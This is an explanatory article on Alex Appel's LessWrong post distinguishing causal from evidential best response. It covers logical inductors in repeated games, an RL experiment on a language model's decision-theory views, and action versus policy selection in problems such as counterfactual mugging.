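# "Two Notions of Best Response" and the choice between actions and policies

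## Causal and evidential best response

Alex Appel published *Two Notions of Best Response*, a short technical post on game theory, on the discussion forum LessWrong on 26 May 2018. Game theory studies choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, and a best response is the choice that serves a player best given what that player believes the others will do. Appel distinguishes two versions of this idea. A player comparing moves can hold its beliefs about the others fixed (causal best response) or let those beliefs change with the move it is considering (evidential best response). The two versions select the same move in most textbook games, but they differ when a player's own choice is evidence about what the others will do, most plainly in a game against a copy of itself.

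The post appeared under the username Diffractor, and Alignment Newsletter #10, dated 11 June 2018, credits it to Appel. Diffractor is Appel, as a later series of posts confirms. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents that series as joint work by Diffractor and Vanessa, and Filan (2021), interviewing Vanessa Kosoy about it, names Appel as Kosoy's co-author. The post builds on Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to logical statements, but Garrabrant did not write it. Appel's distinction is separate from the question of whether to choose single actions or whole policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation an agent might make. That question is central to updateless decision theory.

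### Best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a utility for each player at every combination of moves. Utility is a number that measures how much the player likes the result. When a player is unsure of the others' moves, the expected utility of a move is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. A best response gives at least as much expected utility as any alternative, so a player can have several if they tie.

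A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, each a best response to the rest. Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads at the same moment, and each prefers going first to waiting but much prefers waiting to crashing. In one Nash equilibrium the first driver goes and the second waits, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, both drivers choose at random, with some risk of a crash. A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over moves, which need not be independent, such that each player does best to play its assigned move when told only that move. A traffic light produces one if it shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. No Nash equilibrium of the single encounter gives both drivers an equal chance of going first with no risk of a crash.

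The driver at the traffic light reasons causally, though the case may look evidential because a driver who sees green learns something about the other driver. The driver updates on the green light and then considers what would happen if it waited *while the other driver's behaviour stayed the same*. Correlated equilibrium allows correlated moves but still tests each move with a causal best response.

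Much of the interest in the evidential version comes from the study of embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about, so others can model, copy or predict them. Kosoy told Filan that classical reinforcement learning reduces an agent to an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world. Such a description cannot represent a second machine running the same program.

### Holding the others fixed

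Appel simplifies any game to a contest between player 1 and everyone else. A matrix U has one row for each action j that player 1 can take and one column for each combination i of moves by the others. The entry U(j,i) is player 1's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Player 1's beliefs are a list q of probabilities, one for each column. The expected utility of action j is then

EU(j) = Σᵢ U(j,i) · q(i)

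and j is a causal best response when EU(j) ≥ EU(k) for every other action k. The same q stands on both sides of the inequality. Nothing in the formula mentions causes, but using a single q amounts to assuming that player 1's move makes no difference to the others' moves.

For a given action, take the set of all beliefs q under which it is a causal best response. Appel proves that this set is convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The proof takes two lines. Let j be a best response under q and also under q′, and pick a weight λ between 0 and 1. For any rival action k,

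Σᵢ U(j,i) · q(i) ≥ Σᵢ U(k,i) · q(i)  and  Σᵢ U(j,i) · q′(i) ≥ Σᵢ U(k,i) · q′(i).

Multiplying the first inequality by λ and the second by 1 − λ, then adding them, gives the same inequality for the mixed belief λq + (1 − λ)q′. Since k was arbitrary, j is also a best response to the mixed belief. For example, a player who would carry an umbrella at a 50% chance of rain and also at 80% would carry it at 65%. The corresponding claim for evidential best response is false.

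### Conditioning on the move

The evidential version starts from a larger object. P is a joint distribution over everyone's moves, player 1's included, so P(j,i) is the probability that player 1 takes action j and the others do i. Write P(j) for the sum of row j, the total probability that player 1 takes that action. The expected utility of j is now

EU(j) = Σᵢ U(j,i) · P(j,i) / P(j)

Player 1 evaluates each action using the beliefs about the other players that it would hold on learning that it had taken that action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes evidential decision theory, the general theory behind this formula, as choosing the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory, its rival, ranks actions by their expected effects.

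When P(j) is zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The player is certain it will not take action j, so it has no conditional beliefs about what would accompany that action. Appel gives such an action a range, with the smallest utility in its row of U as the lower bound and the largest as the upper bound. For an action with positive probability, both bounds equal the ordinary expected utility. Action j is an evidential best response when its upper bound is at least as high as the lower bound of every alternative.

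Appel explains the bounds through a small perturbation of P that gives each impossible action a probability ε, a positive nonstandard number smaller than every positive real number. The expectations conditional on these actions then exist, and those conditional on the other actions change by at most an infinitesimal. But the definition doesn't specify how to spread ε across the columns, and depending on the spread, the conditional expectation can take any value between the smallest and largest utility in the row. An action passes if some spread makes it no worse than the rest. Appel suggests thinking of ε as rare exploration, in which a player tries the impossible action on a vanishingly small share of its turns.

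Abram Demski also arrives at limits in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, arguing that any reasonable account of conditioning on a zero-probability action will behave like a limit of cases in which the action has positive probability. Demski adds that this settles little by itself, because the hard part is deciding which limit to take. Appel's test avoids that decision by accepting any limit. This makes it lenient, since it can approve an action that looks good only under the most optimistic account of what would happen.

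The two notions coincide under what Appel calls subjective independence, the condition that all the rows of P are multiples of one another, so that P(j,i) = p(j) · q(i) for some list p of probabilities over player 1's own actions. Dividing any nonzero row by its sum then gives q, so player 1's move carries no information about the others, and the evidential formula becomes the causal one. Every causal best response still passes the evidential test, but because of the generous upper bound, an action of probability zero can pass the evidential test and fail the causal one.

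The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute between the two decision theories to the same source. The columns of a decision table should be independent of the rows. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to evidential decision theory, while requiring causal independence leads to causal decision theory.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player higher utility whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows one player's utility when the other player is a copy of them.

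| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Let q be the fixed probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth 0.2 + 0.8q, so defecting is better by 0.2 + 0.2q. This difference is positive for every q, so defection is the only causal best response.

Let r be the probability that the copy's move matches the player's own, whichever move that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6r, and defecting has one of 0.2r + (1 − r), or 1 − 0.8r. When r is one half, the player's move carries no information about the copy's, and defecting is better, as before, by 0.6 to 0.3. When r is 1, cooperating is better by 0.6 to 0.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever r is above 5/7, about 71%, so the copy need not be perfect.

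Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the copy. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1 million in a second box only if it foresaw that the player would take that second box alone. With the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking only the second. Conditional on the player's move, taking only the second box is worth about $1 million and taking both is worth about $1,000.

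Zero-probability actions complicate this. Suppose a player is certain that it and its copy will both defect. P then assigns probability one to mutual defection, worth 0.2, and zero to cooperation, whose value is bounded by 0 and 0.6. Both actions pass Appel's test, defection because 0.2 exceeds 0 and cooperation because 0.6 exceeds 0.2. The perturbation decides between them. If the copy would share even a one-in-a-billion slip into cooperation, ε belongs in the column where the copy cooperates, and only cooperation survives. Defection survives if the player would slip alone, since ε then belongs in the other column. Evidential reasoning therefore guarantees cooperation between copies only if they also hold suitable beliefs about actions they never take.

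The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibrium, an equilibrium concept based on conditional expectations, in 2003. According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), its original purpose was to rationalize cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, defines it as a joint belief over everyone's actions in which each player's actions have optimal conditional expected utility. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate gains by defecting when the other's move is held fixed. Treutlein also shows that when the players' actions are independent, a dependency equilibrium reduces to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players with incomplete information about one another. This result is the equilibrium counterpart of Appel's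 remark about subjective independence.

Dependency equilibrium adds mutual cooperation to the list of equilibria and keeps mutual defection. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) proves that in two-player games with two moves each, every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition. That definition uses limits, again because the denominators can be zero, and the result fails under a slightly stricter treatment of those boundary cases. So which outcomes count as equilibria depends on how the definition treats moves that nobody makes.

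### The wizard and the toad

Appel's own example gives the opposite result. A player faces a wizard who casts a curse with probability 80% on even-numbered turns and 50% on odd-numbered ones. The player can eat a toad, which is unpleasant but weakens the curse. The payoffs below are a reconstruction that fits Appel's story and results.

| | Cursed | Not cursed |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the toad | 0.1 | 0.9 |
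| Leave the toad | 0 | 1 |

Appel's reported values determine the top row. The bottom row could be any pair that sums to 1 with less than 0.1 for the cursed case, and the conclusion is the same for every such pair.

With a curse rate of c, eating is worth 0.9 − 0.8c and leaving is worth 1 − c, so eating is at least as good whenever c is 50% or more. On even turns, eating is worth 0.26 and leaving 0.20, and the player eats the toad except with a tiny probability ε. Appel made ε an ordinary small number to show that the problem doesn't depend on conditioning on something impossible. On odd turns, both options are worth 0.50 and the player eats half the time. Within each kind of turn, the move carries no information about the curse, so subjective independence holds and eating is both a causal and an evidential best response.

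If we pool the two kinds of turn in equal parts and ignore ε, the player eats on three quarters of all turns, and two thirds of those turns are even. The curse rate given that the player eats is therefore 70%, and eating has a conditional value of 0.34. The player leaves the toad almost exclusively on odd turns, where the curse rate is 50%, so leaving it has a conditional value of 0.50.

| Belief about the curse | Eat | Leave |
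|---|---|---|
| Even turn: 80% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Odd turn: 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled, rate fixed at the average of 65% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pooled, conditional on the move: 70% if eating, 50% if leaving | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Eating is an evidential best response under each of two beliefs but not under their average, so the evidential set is not convex. The same example also proves Appel's point that averaging two subjectively independent distributions can produce a dependent one. The earlier proof fails here because clearing the denominators from the evidential inequality leaves products of entries of P, such as P(j,i) · P(k), and adding two such inequalities does not give the inequality for the average. The causal comparison in the third row has no such products, and eating is still a causal best response there, as convexity requires.

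Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, in which an option that does at least as well in every subgroup does worse overall because people chose it more often where conditions were bad.

### Which correlations should count

The last row of that table is bad advice. Leaving the toad is a sign that the turn is odd but cannot make it odd, so a player who leaves it for that reason goes hungry and gets cursed just as often. Appel modelled the example on the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *Smoking Lesion* gives the usual verdicts that a causal reasoner smokes and a naive evidential reasoner abstains because smoking correlates with cancer.

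The word "naive" matters, though. A player who eats almost always on even turns and tosses a coin on odd ones must somehow be tracking parity. If it notices which of those two dispositions it currently has, it knows what kind of turn it is, and its move then gives it no further evidence about the turn. The evidential calculation then gives the first two rows of the table, and the player eats. Philosophers call this the tickle defence: a smoker who has already felt the urge learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting up. Three instalments of Demski's sequence *CDT=EDT?* (causal and evidential decision theory) discuss the smoking lesion, the third subtitled "Revenge of the Tickle Defense", and *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* withdraws the lesion as a counterexample. The defence seems right for players who can observe their own dispositions, but it doesn't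 help someone who has only the pooled record of past turns.

Self-knowledge of this sort doesn't remove the correlation between a player and its copy. Two deterministic programs with the same code and the same inputs will match however much each knows about its inclinations, because the correlation comes from the deliberation itself, which neither has finished. The causal argument treats the payoff of 1 for exploiting a cooperator as possible, but with an exact copy that outcome cannot occur. A defender of causal reasoning can answer that the player cannot affect the copy's move, so defecting still gains 0.2 or more. That answer is consistent, but it leaves a pair of causal reasoners with 0.2 each, while a pair of evidential reasoners get 0.6 each.

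Some causal theorists would rather change what counts as a cause than accept that result. Demski's argument that the two theories agree assumes, among other things, that the agent knows its own mixed strategy and that its action depends only on its decision. A commenter on *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* objected to the second assumption using this same case, in which two distant copies of a deterministic agent have perfectly correlated actions that can't cause each other. Demski replied that the causation in question is logical rather than physical, and that an agent should regard itself as controlling a perfect copy. On that view a causal reasoner also cooperates, but the view requires a notion of cause that isn't found in physics.

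Most real cases fall between the toad and the exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues say agents can be similar because they share an origin, as when several AI systems come from one base model, or because they independently converge on the same solution to a task. They treat both kinds of similarity as grounds for evidential reasoning, which is persuasive for exact copies. For agents that are merely alike, it depends on whether the player can still learn anything from the similarity once it knows its own leanings, and the 71% threshold above has to apply to whatever correlation remains.

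The matrix P can't settle this, because it contains only probabilities, not the reasons two moves are correlated. A correlation that comes from the parity of the turn looks the same in P as one that comes from a shared program. This fits Kosoy's comparison in the interview with Filan, in which evidential decision theory handles Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory does not, while the reverse is true in XOR blackmail, where paying a letter-writer is evidence that some damage has not occurred but cannot undo it if it has.

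## What learning agents converge to in repeated games

A player needs beliefs before it can compute a best response of either kind. *Two Notions of Best Response* prepared for the study of players that learn their beliefs by playing one game many times. Appel's players form their beliefs by logical induction. Each player's experience determines its matrix P, including whether its own moves seem to carry information about the other players' moves.

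### Logical inductors and exploration

A reasoner with limited time is uncertain even about questions that calculation would settle, such as a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats this uncertainty as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Traders, which are programs with limited running time, buy and sell at the current prices while a slow process proves theorems. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices from which no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

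Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that its prices are calibrated. Roughly, 30% of the statements it prices at 30% turn out to be true, because otherwise a trader could profit from the difference. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, and the algorithm is too inefficient for practical use. It also doesn't make decisions, so to play a game, an agent must look up the prices of the joint outcomes and choose the action with the highest evidential expected utility.

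This method can go wrong for actions the agent never takes. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) describes an agent choosing between $5 and $10. A wealthy trader bets that taking the $10 would turn out worse. The bet applies only if the agent takes the $10, so if the resulting prices lead the agent to take the $5, the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet on the next turn. The usual remedy is for the agent to explore by occasionally acting at random, so that traders who make such bets eventually lose money.

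*Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which writes up another of Garrabrant's ideas, works out how much exploration is enough. An agent that explores with a fixed probability wastes that share of its turns forever. If the probability is 2⁻ⁿ on turn n, the expected number of explorations is only one in total, and a rich trader can absorb the loss. A probability of 1/n avoids both problems, since it falls to zero while the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 14 after a million turns.

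A trader could still distort prices on just the turns that are powers of 2, where these probabilities add up to a finite number. The full scheme therefore makes the expected number of explorations infinite on every infinite set of turns that an efficient program can pick out. The result is density-zero exploration, in which random trial moves never stop but their share of all moves falls to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) points out that long delays in learning whether exploration happened could undermine the guarantee. An update to that post withdraws the concern, provided that feedback arrives soon enough on some of the turns.

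### From calibration to correlated equilibrium

Appel's main result, in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, adapts a proof from Foster and Vohra's *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) to logical inductors. Foster and Vohra consider two players who make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and play a best response to the forecast on each turn, ignoring later turns. Any distribution of play they settle into is a correlated equilibrium.

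The key lemma is that if some action j is never an evidential best response in a convex region of possible prices, then the share of turns on which prices lie in that region and the agent plays j goes to zero. Some other action is better in that region, and exploration ensures that the market reflects this, so the agent soon stops choosing j there.

For the main proof, Appel takes a limiting distribution of the joint outcomes, which must exist at least along some subsequence of turns. He divides the space of possible price matrices into many small convex cells, each with a central matrix P_C. Let w_C be the share of turns on which the prices fall in cell C. By calibration, outcomes on those turns occur about as often as P_C predicts. As the cells shrink, the overall frequency of player 1 playing j while the others do i approaches

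Σ_C w_C · P_C(j,i)

If player 1 keeps playing an action j with positive frequency, then by the lemma, only cells in which j is an evidential best response contribute to this sum. In general the argument stops here, because an action that is an evidential best response in each of these cells need not be one after averaging, as the toad example showed.

Appel therefore assumes subjective independence in the limit. Each P_C(j,i) then splits into p_C(j) · q_C(i), and j is a causal best response to the belief q_C. On the turns when player 1 plays j, the frequency of each combination i of the others' moves is

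Σ_C λ_C · q_C(i),  where λ_C = w_C · p_C(j) / Σ_D w_D · p_D(j)

The weights λ_C add up to 1, so this is an average of beliefs to which j is a causal best response. The set of such beliefs is convex, so j is also a causal best response to the average. A player told only to play j therefore does best to play it. If this holds for every player, the limiting distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

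The toad example illustrates the last step. The curse rate averages 70% on the turns when the player eats. With the rate fixed at that value, eating is worth 0.34 and leaving the toad is worth 0.30. Eating is therefore a causal best response on those turns, even though it fails the evidential test for the pooled matrix.

### Matching pennies against a stronger predictor

The "kinda" in Appel's title refers partly to players of very different strength. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In Appel's example, an inductor tries to mismatch a much stronger inductor, which can predict the action its opponent values most but not random exploration. These payoffs for the weaker inductor fit Appel's description, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01.

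| | Predictor shows heads | Predictor shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Show heads | ε | 1 |
| Show tails | 1 | 0 |

The predictor matches every deliberate move, so choosing heads earns ε and choosing tails earns 0. Only exploratory moves can go unmatched. Suppose the inductor shows heads except when it explores. Its rare exploratory tails each earn 1, which makes tails look better than heads, so the inductor begins to choose tails deliberately. Those deliberate plays earn 0 and lower the average for tails. The two actions balance when tails also earns ε on average. With ε at 0.01, that takes 99 deliberate plays of tails for each exploratory one. Exploratory moves are a vanishing share of all moves, and a hundred times that share also vanishes, so the inductor ends up showing heads almost always.

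Both players showing heads is neither a Nash nor a correlated equilibrium, because the inductor would get 1 instead of 0.01 by switching to tails while the predictor still showed heads. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players randomize at about even odds, which would give the inductor about 0.5.

Subjective independence fails here. Conditional on showing heads, the inductor is sure that the predictor shows heads, but conditional on showing tails, it gives a 99% probability to the predictor showing tails. These beliefs are accurate, and the inductor does badly because its opponent can foresee any deliberate switch.

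### Alternating in Chicken

Appel's other reservation is that inductors might just converge to Nash equilibria, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. His counterexample uses Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.7 | 0.3 |
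| Go straight | 1 | 0 |

Chicken has the same three kinds of Nash equilibrium as the encounter at the crossroads. In the one where both drivers randomize, each goes straight half the time, they crash on a quarter of the turns, and each averages a payoff of 0.5.

Suppose inductor A contains a rich trader that forces down the expected utility of swerving on even-numbered days, and inductor B contains one that does so on odd-numbered days. A then goes straight on even days and B on odd days, and each learns to swerve when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because an inductor that explores by going straight on the wrong day crashes. Each driver's utility averages 0.65. The long-run frequencies match none of the three Nash equilibria of the one-shot game, but they form a correlated equilibrium in which the day's parity is the shared signal.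 The alternation is also a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

Appel calls this argument "admittedly sketchy" and gives no proof that the pattern persists, though he expects inductors generally to develop such patterns.

### Are similar players independent?

A commenter asked Appel whether he could prove that subjective independence holds in any non-trivial case, such as between perfectly symmetric players. Appel links independence to roughly equal computing power, but he assumes independence in his proof without deriving it from anything about the players, which is a serious gap.

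Garrabrant's earlier post offers some support. In it, an inductor plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose both start by cooperating, with the payoffs used earlier for the game against a copy. The imitator can't predict when the inductor will explore, so when the inductor defects to explore, the imitator still cooperates and the inductor earns 1 instead of 0.6. The inductor learns to defect, the imitator learns to predict this, and both end up with 0.2. In the long run, the inductor treats the imitator's move as independent of its own. Garrabrant argues that the same mechanism would lead an inductor to, in effect, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor were no stronger than the inductor.

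Exact copies that also share their pseudorandom numbers explore on the same turns, so when one defects to explore, the other defects too, and each earns only 0.2. Cooperation earns 0.6, so it still looks better, and each player's move remains evidence about the other's. Subjective independence is therefore plausible for similar players that explore separately, but it can fail in the perfectly symmetric case the commenter raised.

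### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a different standard for learning agents. On each turn, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, and each hypothesis in a set gives a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised rewards by an ever-growing total. The theory doesn't use the rewards that untaken options would have given.

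The range of possible outcomes is much broader than Appel's. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can converge arbitrarily close to any joint distribution of play that gives each player more than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin payoff is 0.2 and mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, so agents that care only about the current round can learn to cooperate.

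Cooperation lasts only if hypotheses that recommend defection earn less than they predict when tested. Defection earns 1 against a cooperator, so a hypothesis that predicts slightly more than 0.6 falls short only if the other agent also defects in about half of the test rounds or more. The theorem shows that some pairs of agents meet this condition, but not that most will, and it also allows play very close to mutual defection.

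These agents always average at least their maximin payoff in the long run. In matching pennies against the predictor, that payoff is ε, which is also what Appel's inductor ends up with. The agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential reasoners do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the agents' frequencies of play converge to Nash or correlated equilibria.

### Training a language model against copies

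Standard reinforcement learning leads to a narrower set of outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. If the values become accurate, such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal when the environment responds to that same policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent that uses the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

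*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on whether such training also changes a language model's stated views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot game against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one game, two market vendors choose whether to hold or slash their prices. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Some prompts raised the lone defector's payoff to 10. None used words such as "prisoner" or "defect", though Kimi usually recognized the game.

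For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. Training reinforced answers that scored above the average and discouraged those below it. If 90% of a large group cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.8 and a defector 1.8, so training favours defection even though universal cooperation would give everyone a higher payoff than universal defection. The method differs from the value-learning that Bell and colleagues analyse, but it creates the same pressure because it compares answers while holding the rest of the group fixed.

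After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct, measured over 1,000 samples. On 130 questions from DTBench, a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 answers concerned Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, so the change extended well beyond the training games. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training.

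However, defection in these games isn't always a sign of causal reasoning. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if the copy's move has more than a 75% chance of matching its own. Two instances with the same weights have the same probability of cooperating but can still sample different answers. A player that considers every value of this probability equally likely expects a match only two thirds of the time, so it should defect. If it knows the probability exactly, it learns nothing more about the copy from its own move, and subjective independence holds.

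The experiment covers one model in games much simpler than ordinary training, and the researchers designed it to make the effect easy to observe. They have no estimate of the effect's size in commercial training and think developers might easily override it. The effect also depends on the scoring rule. If both copies received the pair's total payoff, two cooperators would each get 2 in the basic version and a mixed pair would each get 1, so training would favour cooperation. Stronger models have so far tended to be less sympathetic to causal decision theory, which one of DTBench's developers takes as evidence that AI companies don't yet do much of the training that would push models towards it.

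## Choosing an action or choosing a policy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, neither player learns anything before moving. When a player does learn something first, it can choose a single action after the observation (action selection) or a whole policy beforehand (policy selection). This choice is separate from the one between causal and evidential best response, which differ in what the player holds fixed while comparing its alternatives. The two choices are easy to confuse because many standard examples change both at once, but a small card game separates them.

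### A card game about secrets

Garrabrant's *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game*, published on 13 June 2018, describes a game for two players. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is high. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so A wants B to think it is low. B loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If B's true probability is t, B's expected loss is t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p², which is smallest when p = t, so B does best to state t honestly. They play once, in separate rooms, but B is very good at working out how A reasons.

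Showing a low card costs A nothing, and showing a high card costs A a dollar. Hiding a card costs A q², where q is B's guess when A hides the card.

Suppose first that A holds q fixed. A then prefers to show a low card unless q is 0, and to hide a high card unless q is 1. Choosing a policy in advance makes no difference, because A loses q² on average by always hiding and half that by showing only low cards. But if A shows only low cards, a hidden card must be high, so B guesses 1 and A loses 0.50 on average. Always hiding is not an equilibrium, because B would then guess ½, and showing a low card when A has one would reduce A's loss by 0.25.

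Now suppose B's guess depends on A's policy. If A decides after seeing a low card, A still shows it, because losing nothing is the best possible result. B anticipates this and assumes a hidden card is high, so A again loses 0.50 on average. The comparison is different if A chooses a policy before seeing the card.

| Policy | B's guess if A hides the card | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
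|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show only low cards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Show only high cards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show | none needed | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A's average loss is therefore lower in only one of the four combinations.

| | B's guess held fixed | B's guess follows A's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses an action after seeing the card | 0.50 | 0.50 |
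| A chooses a policy before seeing the card | 0.50 | 0.25 |

No random policy does better than always hiding. B's guesses are accurate, so they average ½ whatever A does. The average of p² is therefore ¼ plus the variance of p. A's avoidable loss is that variance, which measures how much A's behaviour reveals about the card.

Garrabrant draws the practical lesson that people who refuse to confirm or deny something do not necessarily have an important secret. A refusal protects a secret only if people with nothing to hide also refuse.

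Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that before the game A would want to commit visibly to hiding the card. If B could see that commitment, the commitment would cause B's guess, so a causal reasoner would make it too. Without a visible commitment, A has to treat its policy as tied to B's guess even though B observes nothing that A does, and this requires more than causal reasoning.

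### Counterfactual mugging

The card game is a version of an older problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

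A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the player already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying now just costs $100. In the card game, the low card corresponds to tails. Hiding it costs 25 cents, but a policy of hiding it saves 75 cents when the card is high. Garrabrant prefers the card game because the problem comes from A trying to keep a secret, not from a stranger who might be playing a trick.

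According to LessWrong's reference page on the problem, causal and evidential decision theory both refuse to pay. Evidential decision theory refuses even though Omega's prediction is correlated with the player's choice, because a player who has updated on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so no correlation with what happens after heads can affect the calculation. This case is in the top right cell of the table above, where B's guess follows A's policy but A decides too late to benefit. The same page reports general agreement that anyone able to commit to paying before the toss should do so, but there is dispute about what a player who made no commitment should do.

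A symmetric variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, removes luck. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the player would have paid after the other result. A player who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and one who refuses because the other result didn't happen ends up with nothing. Updating before choosing can therefore cost a player money in every outcome, not just on average. But this doesn't settle the original problem, where someone who pays after tails ends up $100 poorer.

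### When the two methods agree

In most ordinary decisions, choosing actions and choosing policies lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has observed or done, and the other players' strategies are fixed. Then the agent can change what it does from some situation s onwards without changing anything elsewhere. If the change gains Δ in s, and the agent reaches s with probability P(s) > 0, the whole policy improves by P(s) · Δ. The best policy can't be improved, so it prescribes a best action in every situation that the agent might reach.

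The argument assumes that changing the agent's behaviour in s affects only what happens in s and afterwards. This assumption fails in the card game, where what A does with a low card changes what B infers when A hides a high card. It also fails when several instances of the agent must coordinate, or when one agent passes through the same situation twice without knowing it, because a change in one instance's behaviour may be good or bad depending on what the others do.

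*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that agents should choose policies wherever the two methods differ. In its main example, a researcher can predict perfectly whether a wealthy trading program would give in to blackmail. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that chooses its action at that point pays. If the program instead has a policy of refusing, the researcher predicts this and never releases the virus.

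"Two Notions of Best Response" argues that a policy selector can always imitate an agent that updates on its observations, since updating and then acting is itself a policy, but the reverse isn't always possible. The best policy therefore does at least as well, judged by the agent's beliefs before any observation. This gives a designer a strong reason to build a policy selector, but it isn't conclusive for an agent that has already seen the coin land tails and doubts that those earlier beliefs should still decide what it does.

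Soares and Fallenstein also show that selecting policies isn't enough. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher predicts the program's behaviour from an old copy of its source code. A causal policy selector treats that copy's behaviour as independent of its own choice, so it still plans to pay. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse, because refusing an actual threat would cost $50 million more than giving in. This case belongs in the lower left cell of the card-game table, since the program chooses a policy but holds the prediction fixed.

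### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) avoids updating in a different way. Dai describes an agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is a program that runs S, perhaps in several places, and the agent may be unsure which program it is. For each possible Y, the agent works out what would happen in every program the world might be if S returned Y on input X, including the effects on any predictor that computes the same answer as S. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, without using its observations to set any program's probability to zero.

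Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If it would pay, its final balance is $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, its balance is $100 in both. The agent therefore pays, even though its input shows that it is in the losing branch.

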